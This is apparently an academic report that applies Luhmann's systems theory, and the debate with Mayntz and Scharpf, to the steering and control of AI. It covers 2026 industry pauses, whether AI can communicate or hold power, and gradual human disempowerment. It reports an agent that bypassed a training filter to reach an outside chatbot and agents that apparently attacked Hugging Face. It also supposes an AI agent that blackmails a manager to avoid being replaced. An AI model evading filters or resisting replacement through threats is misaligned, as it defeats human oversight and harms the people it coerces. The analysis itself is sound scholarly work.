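Mayntz and Scharpf returned to the dispute in *Politische Steuerung* (2005), a lecture they gave on receiving a prize founded in Luhmann's memory. Luhmann had compared economic policy to a Hopi rain dance, and the welfare state to trying to inflate cows to get more milk. Mayntz and Scharpf replied with the story of an old Baptist who, asked whether he believed in infant baptism, said, "Man, I've seen it done!" Their point was that political steering does happen.

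They nevertheless moved closer to Luhmann's view of the facts, writing that national governments could steer their economies less precisely than three decades earlier. In the decades after 1945, Western governments had learned to soften recessions and booms through spending and interest rates. Controls on the movement of capital kept investors at home, where the state could influence what they earned after tax. From the late 1970s, governments removed these controls and continued to lower trade barriers. Companies could then produce abroad without losing their customers at home, and governments had to compete for their investment.

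Mayntz and Scharpf therefore blame political decisions rather than the closure of the economic system. The timing supports them. In Luhmann's account the economy was already a closed system long before 1945, so closure cannot explain why steering worked better in 1965 than in 1995. The explanation must be something that changed in between, as border controls did.

This history still gives Luhmann some support. Mayntz and Scharpf concede that the governments misjudged the later consequences of opening their borders. Politicians acted on a political goal, and the result limited what their successors could do, which is close to what Luhmann meant by effects that nobody steers. But better-informed politicians might have done better. In the 1970s, Austria, Sweden and West Germany coped much better than other countries with the combination of inflation and stagnation. Mayntz and Scharpf compare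 economic policy to a regatta in shifting winds, where no crew can guarantee its time of arrival but each can still steer.

Other research supports the same conclusion. Mayntz had found that reforms of German health care failed mainly because organised interests resisted them, an ordinary political obstacle. Financial incentives for companies worked considerably better when governments also explained and promoted them. Mayntz and Scharpf see a parallel in the consumer boycott over Brent Spar, an oil installation that its owner planned to sink at sea. In their view, the company could not have known from lost sales alone what to change, and learned this from the environmental campaign.

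### Reflexive law, context steering and irritation design

Several authors accepted Luhmann's view of closed systems but still looked for ways to influence them. The legal scholar Gunther Teubner and the sociologist Helmut Willke proposed in 1984 that an outside authority should get a system to reflect on its own effects. Teubner called the legal version reflexive law. An ordinary statute limits the cement plant's emissions. A reflexive one might require the plant to publish its emissions, give an environmental officer access to the board, and meet its neighbours at a round table, while leaving the reduction to the plant.

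This suits a legislature that knows little about kilns, but a company can hold every meeting and change nothing. Teubner later put more trust in pressure from the media, protest movements, professions and trade unions, which he considered in no way inferior to legal sanctions. He then proposed constitutions for global sectors of society.

Willke called his approach steering by context. The state sets the conditions under which hospitals, banks or companies decide for themselves, and encourages each to recognise that it is part of the others' environment. An organisation that understands this may give up options that damage the systems around it. This aim is close to Luhmann's modest definition of social integration, quoted in the *Translators' Introduction*, that a differentiated society holds together as long as no subsystem produces problems that another cannot solve. For example, a bank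 may seek profit as long as it does not cause a collapse that the government cannot pay for.

Someone still has to judge which options are harmful, and Luhmann had argued that every observer judges from within some system. Willke first gave this task to the state as first among equals. In later work he wanted parliaments to hand special problems to bodies of experts, such as central banks and regulatory agencies. These bodies know more than parliaments, but they have their own blind spots. A central bank may see the danger in a bank's loans but overlook what higher interest rates do to schools.

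Teubner and Willke say less about how an outsider gets a system's attention, which Mölders takes up. A system can forget an irritation, but Mölders argues that people who want to influence the system can design messages that are harder for it to dismiss as a single odd event.

Timing is part of the design. Journalists who receive a large leak can publish it in instalments, which keeps the subject alive without boring anyone, and a campaign can be timed around elections. The content also has to suit the reader. Mölders cites Julia Angwin, a journalist who investigates technology companies and describes turning big data into "small data", concrete evidence of wrongdoing that lawmakers can grasp. The choice of outlet matters as well. A reporter cannot order a member of parliament to act, but she can find out which local newspaper the member reads for guidance.

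Most messages end up with organisations, whose staff translate them again. A law may commit a country to climate targets, but people in a particular office, with their own background and experience, decide what it means for a given application. In Mölders's account, an intention can therefore change at every stage between parliament and the applicant, and a campaigner can intervene at any of them.

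Stichweh thinks that function systems have become responsive to society's problems by themselves, partly because they want outside support. Mölders doubts that they respond without prompting. Their disagreement is hard to settle with examples because almost every reform has some campaign behind it.

Mölders's claim that better design brings more influence is plausible, but he supports it with examples, not measurements. A test would compare campaigns with similar money and contacts but different designs. He admits that public relations departments use the same techniques. He speaks of steering only when the sender promotes options that take account of the needs of other systems and the natural environment, so the term depends on a motive that outsiders can seldom verify. He warns that the ability to irritate others is very unequal. If everybody expects everybody else's attempts at control,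 little may change.

### Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

During 2026, companies and governments tried several times to slow the development of AI or bring it under control. This section covers events up to early October. Luhmann and Scharpf wrote decades earlier, and applying their dispute to these events is this report's own inference.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It gave up this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This fits Luhmann's theory well, because a promise about safety became a condition about market position. Scharpf's example of two cement companies fits the case equally well, since a laboratory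 that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. His explanation has the advantage of indicating that a rule or agreement that also stops the rivals could change the decision.

Calls for such an agreement followed. A letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026) listed his three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the only step a company can take without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

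OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, did stop some of its work. In July it found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

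A further pause followed in September. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent had bypassed a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and evaluation involving tool use by its most capable models. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, attributed the cancellation to the model's failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope.

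These decisions support Scharpf's view of organisations. People at OpenAI could read a security report, consider its consequences for sales and reputation, and postpone a product. Lawyers may also have influenced the decisions, since the American Federal Trade Commission was already investigating AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

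The pauses are weaker evidence that politics can steer, because no government had ordered them. OpenAI compared its agents' behaviour with its own requirements and tried to reduce the difference, which is almost exactly what Luhmann meant by a system steering itself. The pauses also came after incidents in the company's own systems, and the letter and the attack both happened in July, so it is impossible to tell from the timing whether public appeals had any effect. Following Mölders, one could ask whether the appeals made it harder to treat the incidents as isolated faults.

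On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump had said three days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, October 2026).

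Luhmann's theory explains this outcome better than Scharpf's does. The demand to slow down gave the president a chance to show that he was acting, and the companies agreed to measures on supervision but to no limit on speed. The accord is also not an exercise of power in Luhmann's sense, because it sets no sanction for a breach. It resembles reflexive law, although it is not law, because the companies agree to set up procedures and the results are left to them. Scharpf would look at the auditors. If they let each company see whether the others keep to the agreement, it could hold for a while without a sanction, but only among the companies that have signed it.

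Since August the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand information and ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, including for refusing a request to withdraw a model. American companies have to follow these rules to sell in Europe, so the EU's large market gives it some of the leverage that, on Mayntz and Scharpf's account, single states lost when they opened their borders. In the United States, New York's RAISE Act will bind developers of the most advanced models from January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

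The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The Act does not limit the speed of AI development. Its duties for general-purpose models include documentation and, for the most capable models, assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. The wish for slower development has become a set of questions that a lawyer can answer with "legal" or "illegal", much as Luhmann would have expected.

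Companies can then work out what the legal answer would cost them. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros risks a fine of up to 600 million. If a three-month delay would cost it a billion in sales, paying the fine is cheaper, as it was for the factory on the river whenever a filter cost more than the fine. Keeping proper records costs far less than 600 million, so almost any company that expects the Commission to act will keep them. The Act will probably improve companies' record-keeping more than it slows development.

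## Whether an AI system can communicate and hold power

When the European Commission threatens an AI company with a fine, both parties are organisations, and the AI model is only the subject of their dispute. An AI system might also be a party, giving or receiving orders. Luhmann treated power as a medium of communication, so an AI system could hold power in his sense only if it took part in communication.

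### What Luhmann wrote about computers

Luhmann died in 1998, and *Theory of Society* deals with computers only briefly, mainly as the next medium after writing and print. Dickel (2022), in *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen* ("The Cybernetic View and Its Limits"), quotes a passage in which Luhmann discusses surface and depth. Readers of a book can turn every page, but computer users see only a screen, and the invisible machine behind it can rebuild itself from one moment to the next, for instance in response to what they do.

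Luhmann thought this would loosen the connection between the people who enter data and the people who retrieve it. Someone entering data does not know what others will later retrieve, and they in turn do not know whose authority backs it. A tenant who looks up notice periods in a printed guide can check who wrote it. If she asks a chatbot, the answer draws on millions of texts, and she may never learn whose claim she is reading.

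Luhmann's remarks on machines are hard to fit together. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster distinguished trivial machines, which always respond to the same input in the same way, from non-trivial ones, whose response also depends on their internal state. According to Dickel, Luhmann recognised only minds and social systems as non-trivial and kept a largely mechanical idea of technology. But a machine that rebuilds itself in response to its users is non-trivial.

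Luhmann also held that communication couples only with consciousness. Spreen (2023), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, asks whether that account is still enough, since programs now produce output that differs from anything people put into them. Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, finds that Luhmann deliberately left open the place of computers, including whether they could have structural couplings with communication or consciousness. Quoting Luhmann therefore cannot settle whether an AI system communicates.

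### A partner that does not think

Keenan and Sokol (2023), a lawyer and a computer scientist, argue in *Mind the Gap!* that AI can simulate communication but cannot engage in it. They study explainable AI, which tries to make automated decisions comprehensible to people. Suppose a bank's program rejects a loan application, and a second program explains that the applicant would have got the loan if she had earned 200 euros more a month. The second program supplies two of the three parts of a communication by selecting the information and putting it into a sentence. In their view, only the applicant can supply the third part, understanding, because a computer is indifferent to the meaning of what it processes.

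This reason fits badly with Luhmann's concept of understanding, which Keenan and Sokol themselves describe as more than a state of an individual mind. In a conversation, understanding shows in the next remark. Suppose the applicant writes, "Are you telling me this to get rid of me?", and a chatbot replies that every rejected applicant receives the same kind of explanation. The reply separates the information about her income from the bank's reasons for giving it, which is what Luhmann meant by understanding. Luhmann took for granted that there was a mind behind such a reply, and one can insist on that as a further condition, but his definition contains no test for it.

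Keenan and Sokol add that communication with a program that gives explanations is one-sided because the program cannot change its mind. This was truer of the tools they examined than of current language models, which often revise an answer when a user objects.

Elena Esposito, who co-wrote the glossary *Unlocking Luhmann*, agrees that computers do not think, but she argues that sociologists should study how people communicate with machines instead of asking whether machines are intelligent. In a passage that Dickel quotes, she calls for a concept of communication "sufficiently independent of individual psychological processes" to include partners that are not human. She thinks Luhmann's concept can do this, and she calls the result "artificial communication", in which a partner that does not think informs the user.

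A search engine shows how this is possible. It ranks pages partly by the links that millions of people have placed for their own reasons. The ranking can surprise the user and teach her something, although nobody thought of that list. Spreen quotes Esposito's comparison with a mirror in which people see other observers instead of themselves. Esposito calls this "virtual double contingency". As in ordinary double contingency, the user faces a partner whose answer could have been different and may depend on what she does. But here the uncertainty comes from the choices of many other people, and the program itself does not wonder about her.

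Tække (2025), in *Sociological Perspectives on AI, Intelligence and Communication*, uses the same concept but is more willing to call AI a form of intelligence, one distinct from human cognition. He describes it as a computational technology that has become part of society's communication. In his 2024 Danish article, *AI som intelligens og kommunikation*, he already rejected the usual parallel with human intelligence while treating AI as a participant.

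Tække also argues that AI brings values into communication that the people involved cannot negotiate. Schools are his main example. A pupil who disputes a mark may persuade her teacher to think differently about what makes a good essay, and the next pupil benefits. If she disputes it with a grading program, she may get a better mark, but the standard for the next pupil usually stays the same.

Esposito's account is the most convincing when one side of the exchange is a person. It keeps all three parts of Luhmann's definition and drops only the assumption that someone must have thought the message before it arrived. It explains less about what happens when programs interact only with each other.

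### Two chatbots and a poem

Roth and Lien take up that harder case in *When programmes disagree about programmes* (2026). They asked ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 each to interpret a series of code poems, which are poems written in a programming language. They focus on *Unhandled Love* by Daniel Bezerra, a program a few lines long. It defines an empty category called "love" and raises an error of that type, but has no instruction for handling the error, so it crashes.

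Both chatbots recognised the crash and at first interpreted it similarly, Gemini as overwhelming emotion and ChatGPT as love arriving without warning and bringing a system to a halt. The interpretations moved apart after the two researchers copied each chatbot's replies into the other's conversation and asked for a response. In Gemini's version, the program "dies so the sentiment can live", whereas ChatGPT's replies treated the crash as the failure of a program that had no rules for dealing with love. The replies also began to label the other side "cold" or "romantic", and each chatbot's later output kept to its role as the humanist or the formalist.

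Roth and Lien offer this exchange as an illustration, not a test. They used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, did not control any settings, did not repeat the exchange, and made no comparison with other kinds of poem. They chose which replies to pass on and eventually introduced the concept of double contingency themselves. Both chatbots agreed that it described their exchange, but Roth and Lien do not count this as confirmation, because language models tend to adopt a user's framing.

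A request to respond to a rival interpretation already invites disagreement, so the vignette cannot show that chatbots develop stable roles by themselves. To find out how much the models contributed, researchers would have to repeat the exchange many times, with neutral wording and sometimes with the same model on both sides.

The researchers also asked the chatbots about a person who places two stones side by side, performs a ritual and attributes remarks to each stone. Nobody would say the stones are communicating. ChatGPT's reply accepted the comparison with language models, while Gemini's objected that models, unlike stones, contain something like fossils of earlier communication. Roth and Lien answer that a fossil bears traces of life without being alive. A more important difference is that the person with the stones invents both sides of the conversation, whereas the researchers could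 not know what the next reply would contain. The chatbots therefore contributed something to the exchange, even though people relayed every message.

Roth and Lien's theoretical proposal does not depend on the poem. They suggest that a language model can be one of the programmes that guide an organisation's decisions, rather than only a tool or an agent. If a bank tells its staff to follow a model's recommendations on loans, the model becomes a premise of the bank's decisions, much as a checklist would. This explains how a model can have large effects in an organisation where nobody regards it as a colleague. Staff can read a checklist beforehand, but they have to run a language model to learn what it recommends. In this respect the model is closer to a senior colleague whose rulings everyone has agreed to accept.

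Programs can also respond to one another. For example, a credit agency's program might start to lower the scores of people who move house often. Lenders' programs would then reject more of these people, and the agency's program would later process the results. Roth and Lien consider such a relationship a plausible case of communication if later operations refer selectively to earlier ones, expectations become stable, and each step leads to further steps, but they leave open whether it is one.

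These criteria are looser than Luhmann's. A heater and an air conditioner with different settings also respond to each other indefinitely, in a pattern an observer could predict. Luhmann's definition of communication requires someone or something to distinguish the information from the act of uttering it. A lender's program that reads a score of 540 only as a number does not do this. It would come closer if it marked the score down because the agency had reasons to inflate its clients' scores. So some programs might meet Luhmann's definition, but a chain of automatic reactions is not enough.

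### Actors by attribution

The legal scholar Gunther Teubner, who developed the idea of reflexive law, argues that software agents become actors because others deal with them as actors, regardless of what happens inside the machine. When we cannot predict something from its construction, it helps to treat it as a party that makes offers and has to keep promises. People already treat companies this way, accepting that a company can sign a lease without believing that it has a mind. Teubner has suggested giving software agents a limited legal status, so that they could conclude contracts for the people or firms that use them without becoming full legal persons.

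In Luhmann's theory, human beings are not components of society. They appear in communication as "persons", by which he meant addresses to which others attribute messages and attach expectations. An AI system could be such an address without resembling a human being in any other way.

An AI system seems able to communicate only if others treat it as a party and its output affects how the exchange continues. In the early sixteenth century, a church court at Autun in Burgundy summoned rats that had eaten the barley crop and appointed a lawyer for them. Everyone treated the rats as defendants, but only the lawyer contributed anything to the case. A purchasing program that answers an offer with a lower price does affect the exchange, because the seller's next offer depends on its answer.

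Comparing a software agent to a company can also obscure that a company is itself a system of communications, in which one decision refers to another. If a supplier doubts an employee's promise, she can ask whether the board approved it. A software agent has no such internal communication unless several programs communicate in the demanding sense above.

Dickel warns that Luhmann's theory may make people and computers look alike too easily. Its vocabulary of codes, programmes and information processing has roots in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control in animals and machines. Anyone who describes both people and computers as opaque processors of information will find that they have much in common. Dickel objects that the theory starts from a world already in digital form and leaves out how things get into that form. He doesn't conclude from the theory's origins that it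 is false, since every theory has origins.

Roth and Lien's proposal illustrates the danger, because "programme" has two meanings. Luhmann's programmes are criteria, such as the statute that limits zinc in rivers, whereas a computer program is a set of instructions that a machine carries out. A spreadsheet becomes a criterion only when an office adopts it. A language model can be a programme in both senses, but an organisation has to make it one in Luhmann's sense.

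Dickel recommends studying interfaces, the points where people and machines meet. A chat window shows only text, so users can't see whether a person or a machine is typing. He argues that chatbots work only in a society that is already used to chatting. On this view, people and computers have become easier to confuse partly because people agreed to appear to one another as lines of text. An online benefits form, for example, has no field for recording that an applicant is shaking, which an officer at a counter could notice.

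### An AI system that gives orders

An AI system can hold power as alter, the one who commands, only if somebody treats its output as a decision and complies to avoid a sanction. Suppose a warehouse uses an AI system to plan its shifts, and the system sends a temporary worker, Omar, a message that he must work on Sunday or lose his place on the list for permanent jobs. Luhmann never discussed an AI system as a holder of power, so applying his conditions here is an inference.

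Omar may see the shift plan as the unavoidable result of a calculation and not as anybody's decision. He will then adjust to it as he would to the weather. In Luhmann's terms he attributes it to experience and not to action, so nobody is commanding him. If he does see a decision, he will probably attribute it to the company. Spreen similarly argues that train passengers would notice no difference if an algorithm were driving, and that if the train stopped they would grumble about the railway, as they do now. In both cases the AI system is the organisation's means, as the inspector's letter was in the river case.

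A human foreman also speaks for the company, and Luhmann would still grant him some power of his own, as he did the heads of office whom a minister cannot fully check. The AI system's place in the chain likewise depends on how much latitude it has. If it only passes on a list the manager drew up, it has none. If it chooses who works on Sundays and when to waive the penalty, and workers bring their excuses to it because the manager never intervenes, it is in the same position as the foreman.

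Alter must also appear to prefer obedience to carrying out the threat. Nobody knows whether an AI system prefers anything, but a signalled preference is enough, as in a successful bluff. The message to Omar meets this condition if he believes that the system would rather keep him on the list but will remove him if he refuses. He will judge this by what happened to his colleagues. If managers always put workers who complain back on the list, the threat stops working, as it would for a foreman whose superiors always overruled him.

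In some cases the organisation is a poor candidate for alter. Suppose an AI agent with access to a manager's email threatens to reveal his affair unless he cancels a plan to replace the agent. The company did not want this threat and gains nothing from it. The manager could refuse, but he very much wants to avoid the sanction, and he treats the threat as a demand from the agent. If he gives in, Luhmann's 1975 theory gives an observer good reason to say that the agent had power over him. Luhmann's stricter 1981 statement requires both participants to orient themselves by the medium. Whether the agent does so is the same open question as whether it understands.

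### An AI system that receives orders

Power also needs an ego that could refuse. Older software does not meet this condition. When a payroll program receives a date in the wrong format, it stops with an error message, but nobody thinks it has declined the task. Chatbots do produce refusals, which work as refusals in conversation because the user may ask for reasons or try another wording. But ego must also have something to avoid, so that a threat can make refusal unattractive.

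Some users threaten a chatbot in their instructions, for instance by saying they will delete it if its answer is wrong. A changed answer does not by itself show that the threat worked as a sanction, because any change of wording can alter a language model's output, and its training texts contain many scenes in which people give in to threats.

A better test would copy the case of the machine operator, whose obedience depended on how likely his dismissal was and how bad it would be for him. Researchers could tell a model that the threat is empty, or that deletion would have no consequences because an identical copy will continue. If the model's compliance falls in both cases, as the operator's would, there is the same kind of evidence for an avoidance alternative in the model as in the operator. If compliance stays the same, the threat is merely part of the input. A positive result could still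 come from imitation of human behaviour, but Luhmann's definition would not exclude it for that reason, because the definition concerns what ego does next and not what ego feels. Readers who find this unacceptable have a reason to share Dickel's doubts about the theory.

Developers mostly control models without threatening them. During training, they score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that low-scoring outputs become rarer. A low score is not a sanction in Luhmann's sense, because nobody announces it to a party who then decides whether to risk it. Training removes alternatives instead of making them unattractive. In this it resembles the quiet removal of day shifts from the rota, which would not count as power in Luhmann's later theory either.

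This difference matters wherever an organisation relies on people being able to refuse. Spreen describes a military order as a communicated decision for which both the giver and the receiver remain responsible. German law allows soldiers to disobey an order that violates human dignity, and the army's leadership doctrine expects them to use their own moral judgement. Programmers can build rules of engagement into a weapon, but a rule that stops the weapon is another instruction from the organisation, not an objection by the weapon. For Spreen, accountability belongs to social roles, and machine processes cannot replace it.

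### A ministry without clerks

An invented example shows what happens to power when software replaces people who could refuse. A ministry has 400 clerks, who each decide 25 applications for housing benefit a day. Of these 10,000 applications, 1,000 are missing a document. The minister orders the clerks to reject all incomplete applications, and anyone who disobeys faces disciplinary proceedings. Most comply, but 80 clerks quietly keep telephoning applicants and accepting the document late. If the incomplete applications are spread evenly among the clerks, the ministry rejects 800 a day.

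The minister then replaces the clerks with software, and ten engineers write her rule into it. The ministry now rejects all 1,000 incomplete applications. The software executes her order but does not obey it as the clerks did, so far fewer people accept her decision as a premise when they could have refused it. She gets more of what she wanted while using less power, in Luhmann's sense, within her ministry. Luhmann did not draw this conclusion himself. It is inferred from his definition and assumes that the software has nothing to avoid.

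By Max Weber's definition, the minister has instead become more powerful, because 80 clerks can no longer resist her. An opposition politician who wants to know what the government can do to applicants should prefer this definition. Luhmann's definition, unlike Weber's, takes into account that the minister used to depend on people who had to be willing to carry out her decision.

She still depends on the ten engineers, who may be harder to replace than any ten clerks and can delay a change by saying it is technically difficult. If the ministry rents the software, it also depends on a supplier, who may one day threaten to withdraw the service. The ministry's power over the public also remains. When it orders a family to repay 3,000 euros and the family pays to avoid the bailiffs, the ministry exercises power in the full sense, even if no official has read the letter.

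Luhmann published a study of automation in public administration in 1966. According to Spreen, he argued that automation needs no special ethics as long as it is equivalent to solving the same problems by hand, so the decisions should be the same with or without the machine. In the invented ministry they differ. Some of the 80 disobedient clerks may have been careless, but others had telephoned applicants and discovered that the ministry itself had lost the document. The engineers could write an exception for such cases if they knew about them, but the clerks had reason to keep quiet because they were breaking an order.

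The clerks could influence the minister by raising objections as well as by disobeying. German civil servants must report doubts about the legality of an order to their superior, and to the next superior if the first upholds the order. A language model can also produce an objection, but the ministry can change the model's instructions so that the objection no longer appears, whereas it cannot lawfully order a clerk to stop reporting such doubts.

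Conventional software, like physical force, leaves its users with more decisions than commanding people does, because officials have to write a rule for every kind of case in advance. A language model can apply a general instruction, such as to be strict but not unreasonable, to a case that nobody foresaw. This relieves the minister of decisions, which was one of the main advantages of commanding people, without giving anyone in the ministry the chance to refuse.

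The minister also loses a defence. When a clerk wrongly rejected an application, she could tell parliament that he had misread her order. If the software wrongly rejects one, she can blame the engineers or the supplier, but the rejected applicants will complain to her ministry.

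## Whether AI could make function systems independent of people

The minister who replaced her clerks with software no longer needed them to be willing to carry out her orders. If banks, courts and newspapers made similar changes, whole function systems might need people much less than they do now.

If AI made function systems independent of people, Luhmann's theory would make it hard to say exactly what had changed. In his account, law was already operationally closed before computers. Closure has no degrees, so software that drafts judgments cannot make law more closed. It also cannot remove people from the legal system, because Luhmann never counted them as parts of it.

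### From degrees of autonomy to a claim that can vary

Teubner, who otherwise builds on Luhmann, held that a legal system can partly reproduce itself. Simioni, Barreto and colleagues (2016) report in *Direito e gradualismo autopoiético* ("Law and Autopoietic Gradualism") that he found Luhmann's version too rigid because it ruled this out. Teubner described three stages. In the first, people do not separate law from custom, as when village elders settle a quarrel over a goat by what the neighbours think is decent. Law then becomes partly autonomous once it has rules about its own rules, such as who may change them. It becomes autopoietic when it also draws new norms from its own sources, such as precedents, and these processes sustain one another.

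Legal scholars have used this scale to explain why courts are more independent in some countries and more corrupt in others. Simioni and colleagues object that it turns a description of legal systems into praise for the more autopoietic ones, and that it gives evolution a goal, which Luhmann denied it has. The warning is fair, but a scale can measure how autopoietic a legal system is without implying that more is better.

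Teubner's scale has a different drawback here. It measures how far legal decisions rest on other legal decisions, not how much the legal system depends on people. A court system of a century ago, with hundreds of clerks copying documents by hand, could rank at the top, and replacing every clerk with software would not change its rank.

A closed system can still vary in how far it depends on human minds, how fast it operates, and how easily people can irritate it. It depends on human minds to the extent that its next operation would not happen, or would turn out differently, if nobody understood or decided anything. A standing order pays the rent each month without anyone thinking about it, while a jury's verdict depends on what the jurors understand and decide.

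Faster decisions let a mistake affect more people before it is corrected, because people need time to object. Suppose a rent tribunal misreads a rule about deposits. If it decides ten such cases a week and an appeal takes thirty weeks, 300 rulings repeat the mistake before a higher court corrects it. If software decides 2,000 cases a week, 60,000 rulings repeat it, even though tenants have the same right of appeal and the higher court works as fast as before.

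AI can also make a system easier to irritate. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to turn her complaint into a legal objection, and the tribunal then has to answer it in legal terms. But if a hundred thousand tenants do the same, the tribunal may buy software to sort the objections, and the tenant may find it harder to reach a person who notices what is unusual about her case.

AI could therefore let function systems continue with fewer contributions from human minds, at higher speed, and with less disturbance from people. Law, for example, would remain as closed as Luhmann thought it was. The idea that AI could have these effects is an inference that combines his theory with later work on AI, and he did not propose it himself.

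### The premises

The argument for it has five premises:

1. Function systems consist of communications, not of people.
2. Communications have so far needed human minds in order to continue.
3. AI can supply part of what those minds supply.
4. Because the systems needed human minds, people had influence over them.
5. No function system can restore this influence on behalf of the others.

If all five hold, people could lose influence over the economy, law or politics while these systems went on working.

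This argument depends less on defining society as communications than one might expect. Someone who agrees with Maturana that people produce communications can still say that AI would take over part of the production. The definition makes an economy without people conceivable, whereas a critic who defines an economy as people providing for one another would say that the economy had ended and that machinery was running in its place. She would still be describing the same events and the same loss.

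Luhmann treated society's need for minds as something that had been true so far. In *Theory of Society* he named the computer as the only alternative then in sight to the coupling between communication and consciousness, and he thought the consequences would be incalculable. Minds supply several things. In the polluted river case, the inspector noticed the zinc, the manager understood her letter, and the company chose between a filter and a fine. Any of the people involved could also have refused to do their part.

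AI can supply some of these contributions better than others. A sensor can measure the zinc every hour, and a language model can write the letter. Hippe argues that formal writing is a fundamental medium for coupling adaptive machines with communication. If he is right, AI should take over the most work where that work already consists of forms, contracts and records, as it does in much of law and the economy, and the least where it depends on people being in the same room, as in a primary school.

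None of this requires AI to understand anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which draws on Luhmann and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, considers only whether a system's outputs take part in the continuing process of selection and interpretation. A bank that lends on a model's recommendation no longer needs a loan officer's judgement, whether or not the model has communicated with anybody.

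Of the things people contribute, AI is worst at replacing refusal, because a model's operator can usually switch its objections off. A bank or ministry that replaces its staff with AI may therefore get the understanding and choices it needs without the risk that somebody will refuse. This would not matter much if people had other sources of influence.

### Influence that comes from being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it is a main source of people's influence. They describe how humanity could lose control of its own civilisation through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. AI researchers usually call a machine "aligned" if it does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to societies as well, and distinguish explicit alignment, which people bring about on purpose, from implicit alignment, which exists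 because a system cannot run without them. They discuss the economy, culture and states:

| | Influence that people exert on purpose | Influence that comes from being needed | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Boycotts, strikes, choice of products and employers | Firms need workers, whose wages pay for much of what firms sell | Firms use AI labour, and households have less to spend |
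| **Culture** | Criticism, education, moderation of content | Ideas spread only if people adopt them and pass them on | AI systems write, select and pass on ideas |
| **States** | Elections, consultations | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Governments tax AI profits and automate offices and policing |

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as their example for the economy. Farmers, shippers and baristas mostly don't know the customer, but they supply her because she has money, which she gets mainly by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If firms buy AI labour instead, less money reaches households, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Kulveit and colleagues also present a simple model in which AI takes over all tasks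 within a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse before the last task is automated. The model illustrates what could happen and gives no estimate of how likely it is.

They also cite a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies trade mainly with one another, so neither production nor sales gives them a reason to protect people. In Luhmann's terms, such an economy would be no more closed than today's, since payments already lead only to further payments, but few of the payments would pass through households.

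But being needed does not by itself give anyone a say. A fruit farmer who needs bees avoids spraying while his trees are in blossom, but the bees have no say in what he grows. Medieval landlords needed their serfs but seldom consulted them. Luhmann's theory of power suggests that people who are needed gain influence if they can withhold their contribution and others want to avoid this badly enough, as when maintenance workers can delay a repair. Kulveit and colleagues note that past societies seized property and committed genocide while depending on human labour. They argue that this dependence still set a limit, because a society that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. So the premise about influence holds in a modest form. Being needed gives people valuable protection, and it also gives them a say if they can refuse to contribute.

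For culture, the limit is that an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Ideas that AI systems can store and spread would not face this limit. Kulveit and colleagues cite as an early sign "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can persist because machines reproduce it easily, but it doesn't show that a pattern can persist without people, because people did most of the spreading.

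The best historical evidence concerns states. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and political scientists have found that they can become more independent of their citizens. Norway, however, was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so elections and courts can preserve people's influence after a government comes to need less of their money. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the ministries, so Norway does not show what would happen if a state needed none of this.

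### Whether one system can protect people's influence in another

The last premise is an inference from Luhmann, and it is too strong as it stands. He wrote in *Ecological Communication* that "no function system can step in for any other", a sentence also quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010). But he was writing about functions, so it does not follow that parliament cannot give patients more say in their hospitals.

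Suppose a statute requires a person to review every loan application that a bank's software rejects. If the bank gives its reviewer 400 rejections in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each and will uphold nearly all of them. If the statute also limits her to 20 a day, she has 24 minutes for each and can telephone an applicant who has left something out. People can then influence lending again, because a political decision has changed the conditions under which the bank decides.

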